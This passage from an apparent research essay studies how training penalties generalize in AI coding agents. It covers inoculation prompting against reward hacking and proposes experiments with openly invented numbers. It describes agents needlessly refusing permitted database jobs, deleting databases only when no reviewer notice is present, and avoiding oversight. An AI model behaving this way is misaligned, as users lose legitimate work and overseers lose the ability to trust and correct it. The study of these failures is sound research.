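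Researchers raised other objections in 2026. Dubiński and colleagues found that a sentence phrased like the inoculation prompt can trigger the misbehavior even if it means the opposite, so the misbehavior isn't confined to the original prompt. Wong and colleagues found that inoculation only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Riché and Warncke attribute part of the benefit to having any fixed prompt during training, which weakens the explanation that the prompt works by giving permission. The prompt's meaning still seems to matter somewhat, because Tan and colleagues found that meaningless prompts were not very effective.

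The permission may also need to be in the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents did not protect it against wider misbehavior from reward hacking. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

All this work concerns bad behavior that training rewards, whereas over-caution comes from what training penalizes. None of these experiments tried the reverse, which would be to tell the coding agent during training that this exercise forbids touching the database. The agent might then learn to be cautious only when given that instruction, but if so, it might also be less careful whenever a user forgot to include it.

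### Testing whether a penalty has spread

A trainer who tries any of these remedies needs to check directly whether avoidance has spread beyond the penalized outcome. The following tests combine designs from the experiments on animals, people and models, but they are not an established standard.

| What to vary | Experiments that used a similar design | Version for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
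| Distance from the penalized case | Circles of different sizes; reworded refusal triggers | Live database, scratch database, read-only copy, spreadsheet |
| A free exit | Azrin's escape experiments; models that could leave a chat | Let the agent decline some jobs but not others |
| The cue that signals a penalty | Dinsmoor's rats; the game with an absent supervisor | Show or remove a notice that a reviewer is checking |
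| The penalty, after training | Extinction; Lovibond's shock-canceling button | Continue training with the penalty switched off |
| Whether there was a penalty at all | Che and colleagues' control | Give another copy the same training, but ignore attempts that end in a deletion |

Suppose a researcher trains several penalized copies of the agent and several controls, then gives each group 100 jobs of each kind in a sandbox. The table shows how many jobs each group finished, using invented numbers.

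| Job | Control, may decline | Penalized, may decline | Penalized, can't decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up a live database | 80 | 45 | 78 |
| Clear a scratch database | 90 | 60 | 89 |
| Count rows in a read-only copy | 95 | 80 | 95 |
| Add up a spreadsheet | 95 | 94 | 95 |

The difference between the penalized copies and the controls shrinks from 35 jobs to 30, 15 and 1 as the work becomes less like the penalized case. This is a generalization gradient. The last column shows that the penalized copies can still do the work.

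Declining to clean up the live database might be sensible if the agent would still often delete it by mistake, so the researcher also has to count deletions when the agent can't decline. The agent can't damage the read-only copy, so the 15 missing jobs there are needless avoidance.

These jobs test sideways spread. To test backward spread, the researcher could ask the agent to change the website's language setting, which is in the same configuration file that the agent opened before its accidents. If the penalized copies open the file less often than the controls, even though the job involves no database, the penalty has discouraged an earlier step.

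Next, the researcher repeats the jobs with and without the notice about a reviewer. The comparison is informative only if the notice predicted penalties during training. If the agent deletes databases only when the notice is missing, it has learned to be careful when it sees the notice but hasn't learned the reason for being careful. If it declines more jobs when the notice is present, it is avoiding oversight.

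Finally, the researcher switches off the penalty and keeps training the penalized copies on harmless database jobs, letting only half of them decline. If only the copies that must do the jobs recover, the option to decline was protecting the avoidance from extinction, as the button did for Lovibond's participants. The trainer could then fix the problem by removing that option for a while. If the copies that can decline also recover, switching off the penalty was enough.
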